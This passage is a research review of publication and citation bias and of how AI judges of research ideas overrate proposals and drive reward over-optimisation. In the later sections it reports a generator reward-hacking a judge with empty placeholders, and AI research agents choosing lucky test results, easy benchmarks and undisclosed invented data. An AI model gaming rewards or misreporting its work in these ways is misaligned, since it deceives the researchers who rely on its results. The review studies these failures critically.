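### Do null results get fewer citations?

Citation labels for arXiv papers partly avoid selection by journals, because anyone can post a paper there if it meets basic standards. But the labels still leave out studies that nobody wrote up, which Franco and colleagues found to include most null results. Citation counts may also favor positive findings if researchers prefer to cite them.

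Citations favor positive results in most fields that researchers have checked. *Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) pooled evidence from 52 studies of citation bias and found that articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as articles without them. The ratio was 2.7 when authors explicitly concluded that their hypothesis was supported, so how authors present a finding may matter more than the data. The later study *Selective citation in scientific literature* found a ratio of about 1.5 in research on the health effects of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics.

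A citation ratio of 1.6 between positive and null papers would bias the labels without determining most of them. Suppose citations within a field and year follow a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.2 on the log scale. In a pair with one positive and one null paper, the positive paper would then have more citations about 61% of the time, or about 72% with a ratio of 2.7. Citation bias also multiplies the effect of publication bias. If successes were three times as likely to be published and then received 1.6 times the citations, the average successful study would collect almost five times as many citations as the average failure, counting unpublished studies as zero.

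Journal prestige may explain much of the difference in citations. Gøtzsche's *Citation bias* describes an analysis of 458 medical articles in which studies with significant results received twice as many citations, but the association vanished after adjustment for the journals' impact factors. Gøtzsche warns that this adjustment can hide a real effect, because a positive result may increase a study's citations by getting it into a better journal. Either way, training labels based on citations favor the positive paper in a pair.

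Some studies have not found that supportive results are cited more. Gøtzsche cites a study of reviews of pneumococcal vaccines in which unsupportive trials were twice as likely to be cited as supportive ones, perhaps because they were newer. *Effect Sizes, Power, and Biases in Intelligence Research* found no overall citation bias, and significant signs of it in only 8 of 126 meta-analyses. Duyx and colleagues found the weakest evidence of bias in the natural sciences, so it may have less effect on a judge trained mostly on physics.

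The evidence for machine learning is indirect. In *Did AI get more negative recently?*, Beese, Altunbaş and colleagues (2022) classified more than 41,000 papers on machine learning and language processing by their stance towards earlier work. Papers that mainly criticised earlier work received more citations than papers that extended it. But critical papers can report striking findings rather than null results. One of the study's examples showed that a language model's high score on a reasoning test came entirely from statistical cues in the data. A paper reporting that its own new method didn't help would probably receive fewer citations.

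Even a useful null result may go uncited. Of 11,069 researchers surveyed for *The benefits of sharing null results*, 68% had used other people's null results in some way, but only 22% had cited one in a journal or book. Null results had led 13% to cancel a planned project. A cancelled project usually produces no paper to cite the null result, even though preventing months of wasted work is one of the most valuable things a null result can do.

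### Asking experts instead

Developers can avoid using citations by asking experts which ideas they prefer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected such preferences among ideas for AI safety research. It is a test, not a training set, but it shows how hard it is to get reliable labels from experts.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to questions modelled mostly on real projects. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them scored each proposal. At first, they agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher held a preference with strong confidence after the discussion, researchers outside the pair agreed with it 68%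 of the time.

Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. To estimate human agreement, they took a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person whose preference became the label. These scores favoured the same proposal as the label 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% in a more conventional comparison, in which another researcher had scored both proposals, but this covered only 50 pairs.

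Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were within the range expected from guessing. Some of Fable 5's shortfall seems to come from applying a different standard than the researchers did. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it scored only about a quarter on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although both they and the researchers were instructed not to focus on that. When the team hid the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

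The 77% measures agreement on clear cases. For an ordinary pair of proposals, a developer should expect agreement closer to the original 53%. Neither figure measures how often experts are right, because nobody carried out the proposals.

Expert labels avoid the citation filter. No paper has to exist, nobody has seen any results, and a proposal that the researchers dislike stays in the data with a low score, although an AI filter had already removed some of the weaker proposals. But experts learned much of what they know by reading the same literature. When Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions, they attributed 23% of disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Those expectations will tend to be too high for techniques whose failures went unpublished. Researchers also remember their own failed experiments, but Si and colleagues'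 results suggest that this doesn't make them reliable judges of untested ideas.

The scoring guide may have added a preference for familiar ideas. A proposal earned a 5 if it was comparable to one from a full-time AI safety researcher and a 1 if it was comparable to typical language model output. An unusual but excellent idea might not resemble either.

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) took next steps that authors had already recommended in 19 machine learning papers and paired each with a plausible alternative from a similar paper. Eight models picked the authors' direction, regardless of the order of the options, in 45% to 67.5% of 80 pairs. A rule that picked the option closer to the paper in wording and subject would have scored 80%. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choices as correct answers, which seems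 wise, since authors may save their best idea for their next paper.

### Impact and success

The best argument for learning from the community's judgement is that it contains information no single experiment can provide. An experiment tests one version of an idea against one baseline in one setting. Citations can reflect the experience of hundreds of people who tried to use the idea in their own work, and a method that works only for its inventors should eventually lose its users. Citations also reflect whether a result mattered. A judge trained only on benchmark wins might rate a reliable half-point gain on a benchmark nobody cares about above a partly successful attempt at an important problem.

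How well citations track reproducibility seems to vary by field. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) found that citations were either unrelated to replication or positively related to it, and described the results for machine learning as encouraging. In systems biology, *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* estimated that reproducible models published from 2013 to 2020 received about 30% more citations. But *Pandora's Box* describes a study of replication projects in psychology, economics and general science journals, in which papers that failed to replicate had received more citations than those that succeeded. Citations fall only modestly after a failed replication. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, estimated an average drop of 14% for 228 papers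 that had failed to replicate.

A judge trained on citations is better suited to estimating how much an idea would matter if it worked than how likely it is to work. Suppose a safe idea works 60% of the time and earns 10 citations when it does, while a risky idea works 5% of the time and earns 80. If nobody publishes the failures, the judge is trained only on papers with 10 citations and papers with 80, so it will rate the risky idea higher, even though the safe idea averages 6 citations per attempt and the risky one 4. A lab might still reasonably choose the risky idea, but it would need to know that the chance of success was 5%, which it can't learn from citations to published papers.

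## Tests of whether AI judges are too optimistic

If published papers leave out most failures, a model trained on them should predict too many successes. Several tests bear on this prediction, though most used general-purpose language models instead of models built to judge ideas. The results are easy to misread because optimism and overconfidence are different. An optimistic model overestimates how often experiments succeed, while an overconfident one assigns too much probability to its answers, whether it predicts success or failure. For example, a model that gives each experiment a 95% chance of failing when only half of them fail is overconfident and pessimistic.

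### Weak proposals that models approve

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *SoundnessBench* whether models can recognise a badly designed study before anyone runs it. They started with 35,209 submissions to the ICLR conference from 2022 to 2026 and kept 1,099 whose reviewers largely agreed about soundness, meaning how well the methods could support the claims. They labelled the 641 submissions with an average soundness score of 3 or more as sound, and the 458 with a score of 2 or less as weak. A language model then rewrote each paper as a proposal, with a hypothesis and planned experiments but no results.

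With a standard prompt, 12 models approved on average 74.0% of the weak proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. For the weak proposals, approval ranged from 35% for GPT-5.4 to 98% for Llama 3.3. One weak proposal was for a speech-processing method that would need less computation, but its metrics included no measure of how much computation the method used. GPT-5.4 identified this omission and approved the proposal anyway. The models do detect blatant flaws. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approvals fell from 77 to 1.

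Ho and colleagues tried a stricter prompt, which instructed the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly rigorous. The models then approved only 19.9% of the weak proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected everything. The gap between the two approval rates changed only slightly, from 18 points with the standard prompt to 16 with the strict one, so the strict prompt made the models approve fewer proposals without making them better at telling sound proposals from weak ones. A rule that approved any proposal over a certain length had a gap of 22 points, although Ho and colleagues used the labels to set its cutoff.

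The 74% figure is a poor measure of optimism because the prompt didn't tell the models what share of proposals were sound or how strict ICLR reviewers were. A model less strict than the reviewers would approve many weak proposals even if it expected most of them to fail.

The reviewers had also seen each paper's results, but the models had not. To check whether this mattered, 12 machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The models approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers called unsound, almost the same as the 65.3% they approved when ICLR scores were used to label the same 327 proposals.

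The published scores imply that the experts approved about 17 of the 208 proposals that the ICLR labels marked as weak (8%) and 69 of the 119 marked as sound (58%). That is a gap of 50 points, compared with 18 for the average model. So a proposal without results contains enough information to reject most weak designs, and the models used it poorly.

Publication bias is at most an indirect cause of this leniency, because whether an experiment is sound doesn't depend on whether the idea it tests works. Models have probably read more accepted papers than rejected ones, which could leave them with few examples of bad design, but that is selection by quality, not by result. A system that retrieved related papers before scoring each proposal was still lenient, approving about two-thirds of the weak ones at the strictest cutoff tried.

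### A trained habit of agreeing

Developers usually start with a base model, which only continues text, and turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of helpful answers. Assistants may learn along the way to be agreeable, and therefore to praise whatever a user shows them. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model, Qwen3.5-35B:

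| Prompt | Version | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Base | 81.0% | 92.5% |
| Standard | Instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 92.8% |
| Strict | Base | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Strict | Instruction-tuned | 10.7% | 17.2% |

With the standard prompt, the base and instruction-tuned versions give practically the same results, so instruction tuning didn't create this model's leniency. The remaining explanation is the base model's training text, which includes the filtered literature but also much else, possibly including conversations with agreeable assistants. The base model went from approving nearly everything to rejecting nearly everything when given the strict prompt, so its answers seem to depend more on how strict the prompt is than on any stable estimate of how often research is sound. The comparison covers only one model, and other developers tune their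 models differently.

Models are also generous when they can see the results. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger et al., 2026) had three models review 50 complete ICLR submissions. Human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and Llama 4 and Qwen3 both gave 7.9. GPT-5's scores correlated moderately with the human ones (0.62), but Llama 4 scored rejected papers as highly as accepted ones. The models could see whether the experiments had worked, so overestimating the chance of success can't explain their scores. The same generosity probably accounts for some of the approvals in SoundnessBench.

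### Predicting results in natural science

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict the actual results of experiments. Its 405 questions came from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 31, 2025, later than the models' training data. Each question described an experiment, and the answer was its result, given as a multiple-choice option, a number or a short explanation. Fifteen models got between 14% and 26% right, and human specialists got about 20%.

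The specialists were much better than the models at knowing which of their answers to trust. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they thought nobody could answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they thought most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the question.

That is strong evidence of overconfidence but shows little about optimism, because Sehwag and colleagues didn't sort the wrong answers by direction. A model could have failed by predicting effects that didn't appear or by missing effects that did. Their data are public, so someone could count the two kinds of error. Even that count would be limited, because the questions come from published papers, where a model that tends to predict publishable results would be right more often.

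One test in biology found that models were too pessimistic. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) collected 96,000 hypotheses, such as that a certain drug makes a particular gene more active in one line of cancer cells. The data supported exactly half of them. For each hypothesis, models read the results of up to 16 related experiments and estimated the probability that it was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities were too low on average. Their squared error was no better than if they had always answered 50%.

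These low estimates may be sensible. Igoe and colleagues deliberately balanced the data, and if most drugs don't affect most genes, true hypotheses of this kind are rarer in nature than in their test. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3, on the balanced outcomes, and its average forecast moved close to 50%. This supports the publication bias argument's assumption that a model's expected success rate follows the rate in its training labels, although researchers chose the rate in this case.

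Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, also found errors that look pessimistic. They asked six models when scientific advances would appear, and all six gave dates that were too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. But the questions covered only advances that had appeared by March 2026, so any forecaster unsure of the dates would put some later than that and look too pessimistic. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, no model got more than 53% right, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

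### Simulated participants who respond too well

Some psychologists use language models in place of human participants. They give the model a description of a person and an experimental condition, have it answer as that person might, and analyse the answers as if people had given them. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) summarises a large test of this method by Cui and colleagues. Across dozens of psychology experiments, GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of the published main effects. It often produced larger effects than people had, and significant effects where the original studies had found none.

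Publication bias could cause such errors. A model trained on reports of hundreds of treatments that worked, and few that didn't, may answer as though the next one should work too. Another explanation is that simulated people may answer more alike than real people do, which makes even a tiny difference between two groups statistically significant.

Hoq and Weninger's own experiment suggests that the exaggeration depends on the model. They studied how credibility labels change people's and models' ratings of news headlines. The labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's ratings and 17% in a small Llama model's ratings. A bias in the scientific literature doesn't easily explain the difference between the two models, since both presumably learned from much of the same literature.

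*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) suggests the opposite of what Cui and colleagues found. Its simulated participants seldom reproduced findings that had failed to replicate with real people, but they did reproduce some that had replicated. Models that repeated whatever the literature claimed would have reproduced both kinds. However, the models may have been trained on reports of the failed replications.

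### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

The before-and-after ratings that Si and colleagues collected measure optimism in human reviewers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the average changes:

| Rating | Ideas from a language model | Ideas from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
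| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Publication bias in what the reviewers had read should have raised their expectations for both groups of ideas. Effectiveness ratings fell by 1.88 points for the language model's ideas but hardly changed for the human ones, so a general belief that research tends to work can't be the main cause of the drop. Reviewers may also have held finished work to a higher standard, which would explain why even the human ideas lost 0.63 points overall, but that too would affect both groups.

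A more likely cause is how the language model's ideas were chosen. The system generated about 4,000 rough ideas per topic and ranked them in an automated tournament. Picking the few that look best out of thousands favours ideas that look better than they are. An AI judge used in the same way would have the same problem even if its training data contained every failure.

### Lee's test on clinical trials

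Lee proposed a more direct test of optimism. Several models would estimate the chance of success for each of 200–500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. They would see only what was known when each trial started, such as the drug, the disease and the design. Lee predicts that the models will give high probabilities to trials that went on to fail.

That result alone wouldn't prove optimism, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives some failed trials a high chance of success. A better test compares the average forecast with the share of trials that succeeded. The sample would also have to include trials whose sponsors never announced a result, or the test itself would be subject to publication bias.

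In a second proposed experiment, models would make the same forecasts after reading about related trials. Some models would see only successes, some only failures, some both, and some both with an explanation of each failure. Lee ran neither experiment but expects forecasts to get worse when models see only successes.

The closest equivalent is older. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?*, asked five language models whether trials would succeed, and compared them with HINT, a model built for this task:

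| Model | Successful trials identified | Failed trials identified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 mini | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 | 96% | 9% |
| HINT | 58% | 47% |

GPT-4o did slightly better, identifying 15% of the failures according to the paper's table and 21% according to its text. The GPT-4 models were tested on only about 40 trials each, but GPT-3.5 was tested on more than 2,000.

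These figures may reflect extreme optimism, but we can't be sure because the models gave verdicts without probabilities. A model that gave every trial a 55% chance of success would predict success for all of them, yet its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated if 55% of the trials succeeded. HINT predicted failure far more often but was hardly better at telling the two groups apart, so less optimism doesn't guarantee better judgement.

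Someone could now run Lee's version with less risk that the answers are already in the models' training data. *CT Open* (2026) describes a platform for predicting trial outcomes, and *DeepImagine* (2026) says that its summer 2025 collection contains no trial with results released before August 31, 2025. This lowers the risk only for models whose training data end before that date.

### Overconfidence where no journal is involved

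Language models also overestimate success where journals have not filtered the results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. In a second experiment, the models had a 50% chance of being able to solve each task and learned the result of every task they accepted. After eight tasks, their average forecast was still above 50%.

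*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) found a similar result for open problems in mathematics. The model gave itself an average 62% chance of solving each of 87 conjectures, and it solved nine (10%). Models can also be too optimistic about people. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 overestimated by 33 percentage points how likely learners were to get the next step of a problem right, and by 47 points when it had more context.

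So models can be optimistic for reasons other than publication bias in journals. But selective records may still contribute. People mostly post code that runs and proofs that work, and rarely post their abandoned attempts, so a model may learn too high a success rate from these sources too.

Models do much better when they are given an unfiltered record. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), they read how often various AI agents had succeeded at cybersecurity tasks and then estimated another agent's success rate. The average calibration error was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. This suggests that much of the optimism comes from a poor starting estimate. Publication bias would produce such an estimate, but other causes could too.

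### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Lee suggests checking whether models make larger errors in medical specialties with a wider gap between the success rate reported in published trials and the actual success rate of registered trials. Chauhan's null result gap is a similar measure. It is 56 points for psychology, and rough estimates put it at 60 for drug discovery and 35 for cancer biology. Three fields are too few for such a comparison. The drug discovery figure is also based largely on attempts to reproduce cancer studies, so two estimates for closely related research differ by 25 points.

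The comparison could also mislead. Suppose 80% of published trials report success in each of two specialties, but the true rate is 50% in one and 20% in the other. A model that forecasts a 60% chance of success for every trial will be 10 points too high in the first and 40 in the second. Its errors will be larger where the gap between published and true rates is wider, even though it has learned nothing about either literature. Researchers should therefore compare specialties with similar true success rates but different publication habits. If 30% of trials succeed in both specialties, but 50% of published trials report success in one and 90% in the other, publication bias should produce higher forecasts in the second, while general overconfidence and agreeableness should produce no difference.

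Rewording the question would test for agreeableness. Researchers could ask for the chance of success in half of the runs and the chance of failure in the other half. A model that has learned too high a success rate might answer 70% for success and 30% for failure. A model that answers 70% to both questions is agreeing with whichever outcome the question names.

The cleanest test would create publication bias on purpose. Researchers would take a large set of experiments with every outcome recorded, then train one copy of a model on the full set and another on the same set with nine out of ten failures deleted. Both copies would then estimate the chance that new experiments succeed. If a fifth of the experiments succeed, the first copy's estimates should average about 20% and the second's about 71%. Overconfidence and agreeableness would affect both copies, so the difference between their estimates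 would come from the deleted failures. This would measure how strongly a model absorbs publication bias, but not how much today's models have already absorbed from the real literature.

Researchers could ask a model whether each proposal's design is sound and, separately, whether its method will beat the baseline. They would then carry out a random sample of the proposals, including ones the model rejected. A model that approves weak designs but accurately forecasts their results is a lenient reviewer that could still help researchers choose which ideas to try.

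## What happens when a biased judge becomes a reward

The harm from a judge's bias depends on how strongly people select for high scores. A lab that uses a judge to discard its weakest ideas can tolerate an error that would badly distort the training of a generator on the same scores.

### From a shortlist to the best of 100

Suppose a judge's score for an idea is the idea's true quality plus a publishability error, which is how much more publishable the idea looks than its quality warrants. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Both are measured in standard deviations of quality, with the average idea at zero.

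The judge's error does the least harm when the lab uses the judge to make a shortlist. Suppose the judge picks ten ideas out of 100, and the lab runs all ten. Their average score is about 2.4, but their average quality is only about 1.2. If the experiments show which of the ten is best, the lab gets an idea of quality about 2.4. A perfect judge would have found one of quality 2.5, so the error makes very little difference.

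A lab that can run only one experiment must pick the top-scoring idea. Scores have a standard deviation of 1.41 (the square root of 1 + 1), and the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning idea therefore scores about 3.55, of which half is quality (1.77) and half is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that the winner's margin over the mean is divided between quality and error in proportion to their variances. If the error had three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the winning score would be quality.

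| Candidates | Top score | Its true quality | Quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.46 | 1.23 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The judge is still worth using at every number of candidates, since it achieves 71% of the gain from a perfect judge. But the winner's true quality falls further below its score as that number grows.

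*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value will on average be worth less than its estimate, even when the judge's estimates are unbiased. The option is chosen partly because its error happened to be favourable. If 30 options are all worth nothing and each estimate has a standard error of one, the highest estimate will be about two on average.

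As Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the estimate is too optimistic, but the decision may be fine. In the example, the idea with the top score is still the best choice of the 100. The lab makes a mistake if it would fund only an idea of quality 3 and believes it has found one. Asking the judge to score the winner again won't help much, because a learned preference for publishable ideas will affect the second score too.

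The chosen idea itself tends to be worse when the judge is less accurate about some ideas than others. Suppose 50 of the 100 ideas resemble published work and the other 50 are unfamiliar. The judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the familiar ideas and 2 on the unfamiliar ones, while true quality varies equally in both groups. The top-scoring idea will almost always be an unfamiliar one with a score of about 5 and a quality of about 1, although the best-scoring familiar idea has a quality of about 2. A judge that moved its scores towards the average when it had little evidence would avoid this mistake.

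### What reinforcement learning adds

Picking the best of many leaves the generator unchanged, so the judge can only choose among ideas the generator already writes. In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores change the generator. Each round of training makes high-scoring kinds of ideas more common, and the judge then scores new ideas from the changed generator. After enough training, the average idea might score as well as the best of 100 did before. In the simple model, its quality and its error would then both be 1.77. Picking the best of 100 from the new generator would add another 1.77 to each.

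In the simple model, then, quality keeps rising, but half the optimisation is wasted. Real judges can do worse, because what they learned from published papers may stop being true of the ideas that training produces. Authors have to show evidence to get published, so a sophisticated description in a paper often goes with work that succeeded, but a generator can write the description without doing the work. Wen and colleagues' judge tended to favour complex or specialised ideas. A generator trained on its scores would probably learn to add complexity, and might eventually write ideas unlike anything in the judge's training data.

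The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how optimisation can concentrate on the outputs that a reward model overrates most, even when the model is accurate on average. This is usually called reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure.

*Debate as Reward* (2026) trained a generator to answer research questions with ideas, using an AI judge that compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper. During training, the generator began to write placeholders instead of ideas. The judge, which could see both the question and the abstract, filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, decided that it matched the abstract, and gave full marks. The developers noticed this and numerous other forms of reward hacking by reading outputs, and they responded by rewriting the judge's instructions and having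 several AI agents deliberate. An idea that merely looks more publishable than it deserves is much harder to catch by reading outputs than an empty placeholder.

### How far a reward can be pushed

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require huge numbers of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

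They measured how far optimisation had moved the outputs with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true gain from picking the best of n answers closely followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. With this method, d grows very slowly. It is about 1.3 for the best of 15 candidates, 1.9 for the best of 100 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried. An agent that picks one of 15 candidates is therefore applying fairly little pressure.

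Reinforcement learning can move the model much further from its starting point, but it also needs a larger d for the same improvement, so distances aren't comparable between the two methods. Its curve was similar, with log d in place of the second d. A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from that starting point. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect on true scores as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

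Independent noise like that in the best-of-100 example can't explain the fall, because with such noise true quality would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame outputs that had moved outside the reward model's training data. Their example is a reward model that learns that longer answers are better, which is true of the answers it was trained on but not once answers get long enough.

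More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. In this model, an option that never appeared in a comparison has an expected gain of zero, however hard anyone optimises. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted dependence on M closely. By this rule, going from the 6,000 training pairs of Wen and colleagues to the 720,341 of Tong and colleagues would raise the limit by only about a quarter.

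Even that assumes the labels are right, or wrong only at random. Aouad and colleagues found that the pattern persisted when noise had flipped a third of the labels, but publication bias doesn't cancel out as random mistakes tend to. Both sets of experiments defined the truth as the large reward model's scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they left out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Publication bias is such a mismatch, so a judge could reproduce its labels perfectly and still reward the wrong ideas.

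Publication bias also limits some known remedies for over-optimisation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, and proposes pessimism, which means lowering the scores of unfamiliar outputs. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that a pessimistic method can achieve the best possible result in its framework, while simply picking the highest-scoring output may not. Pessimism should help with ideas unlike anything in print, but not with a popular kind of idea whose failures went unpublished, because the judge has plenty of data on that kind and won't treat it as unfamiliar. Several judges trained on the same literature would probably all overrate it.

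### Scientific Thinker

Tong and colleagues have gone furthest in using a learned judge of research as a reward. They used a small version of their citation judge to train Scientific Thinker, their model that generates follow-up ideas. The training set was 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025.

The trained generator and its untrained version each proposed a follow-up idea for each of the same 200 papers, and three language models judged which idea had more potential impact. The majority preferred the trained generator's idea 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time on 200 papers from later in the year. The trained generator also won 54% of comparisons with three leading models, up from 30% before training.

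As a control, Tong and colleagues trained another copy of the generator with an ordinary language model as the judge, one that had never been trained on citations. That copy won 73.0% of comparisons with the untrained generator, and 70.5% on the later papers. Most of the improvement over an even split therefore came from optimising for what a language model likes, without any citation training. Using the citation judge instead raised the win rate by 8.5 points, and by 12.5 points on the later papers. With 200 comparisons, the first difference could just about be luck, but the second is harder to dismiss.

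Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas, so we don't know whether training made them more likely to work, less likely or neither. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) has the same limitation. It rewarded a generator for predicted impact, and language models again rated the trained generator above both the original model and one trained on examples.

One reason to distrust language models as scorers here is that they may favor AI-written papers. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference in which AI reviewers scored 100 human papers and AI-written papers on the same topics. The system that wrote the AI papers ran no experiments and predicted its results instead. AI reviewers still scored the AI paper higher in 66% of pairs and the human paper higher in 26%. Human reviewers didn't share this preference.

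The same AI reviewer had seemed reasonably good when Li and colleagues tested it on human papers, predicting acceptance with 74% accuracy. That test didn't show how it would treat AI-written papers. Li and colleagues trace the preference partly to writing style. They also found that AI reviewers persistently marked down human papers that discussed topics such as risk and fairness, including papers that human reviewers considered valuable. If the models that scored Scientific Thinker have similar biases, part of its 81.5% could be due to style.

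Carrying out 100 ideas from each version of the generator would be a much better test. At Wang and colleagues' average of 65 chip-hours per experiment, it would take about 13,000 chip-hours.

### When AI systems choose which results to report

A judge influences the literature when automated systems also run the experiments and write the papers. Papers written by AI with varying amounts of human help have already passed peer review at a main conference and several workshops. If such systems report their results selectively, they add more filtered results to the data that future judges learn from.

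*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems for this. Both try several versions of an experiment and use a language model to decide which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues invented a classification task that couldn't have been in the models' training data, and collected sets of five candidate experiments ranked from best to worst. At first, each candidate had the same rank on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results appeared to have the best test result.

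| System | Worst candidate chosen, original scores | Worst candidate chosen, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0% | 49% |

A test score is supposed to be a final check. A system that uses it to choose among candidates will tend to report a lucky one, like a researcher who reports the best of ten seeds. If five candidates are equally good, the best test score will on average be too high by 1.16 standard deviations of the noise. The reversed condition also had an obvious warning sign, because a method that does badly in training and validation but very well on the test probably has a bug.

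Luo and colleagues found other choices that a reader of the finished paper could easily miss. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each benchmark, 47% of the benchmarks it chose came from the easiest group, compared with 18% when it couldn't. In 5 of 20 runs of another test, it used only part of the data or invented its own dataset, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention this. Three of those runs reported perfect accuracy on a benchmark whose wrong labels should have limited legitimate methods to 70% or 80%. Neither system in the study trained on the test data, and Luo and colleagues found no sign that either chose metrics to make its results look better. They tested only two systems, both from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

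Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could tell flawed research projects from clean ones. They gave it 200 projects for each kind of flaw they studied, half of them clean. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. This is the most worrying result for developers who take labels from finished papers, because they have only the paper to go on.

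### Chauhan's amplification index

Chauhan argues that such systems would make publication bias worse at each step. A system that looks for evidence on a hypothesis will mostly retrieve papers that support it, a language model will turn them into a confident summary, and an AI evaluator will reward the confidence. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource. Many early studies supported it, but a large replication across many laboratories found little evidence for it. A system that retrieves only the early papers could propose a new ego-depletion treatment without making up any facts.

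The process can repeat if other systems cite the proposal as evidence, so that the theory seems to gain support without a new experiment. Chauhan compares this with model collapse, in which models trained on their own outputs gradually lose the rare cases in the original data. Here the rare cases would be null results. The comparison is plausible, but nobody has measured this effect in a scientific literature.

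Chauhan also tries to put a number on the amplification. The amplification index multiplies one factor for retrieval, one for generation and one for evaluation:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.18

On this basis, Chauhan argues that a standard system could roughly double the distortion in the literature. The number doesn't support that conclusion, because the three factors are assumptions. Chauhan calls them conservative and relates each to published findings, but those studies measured other things. The retrieval factor is based partly on how much more often strong results get published than null ones, which is weak evidence of what a search tool returns. The evaluation factor comes from studies in which AI judges favoured the first or the longer answer, and neither habit necessarily favours positive results. The definition also requires every factor to be at least 1, so the index could never show that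 a system had corrected a bias.

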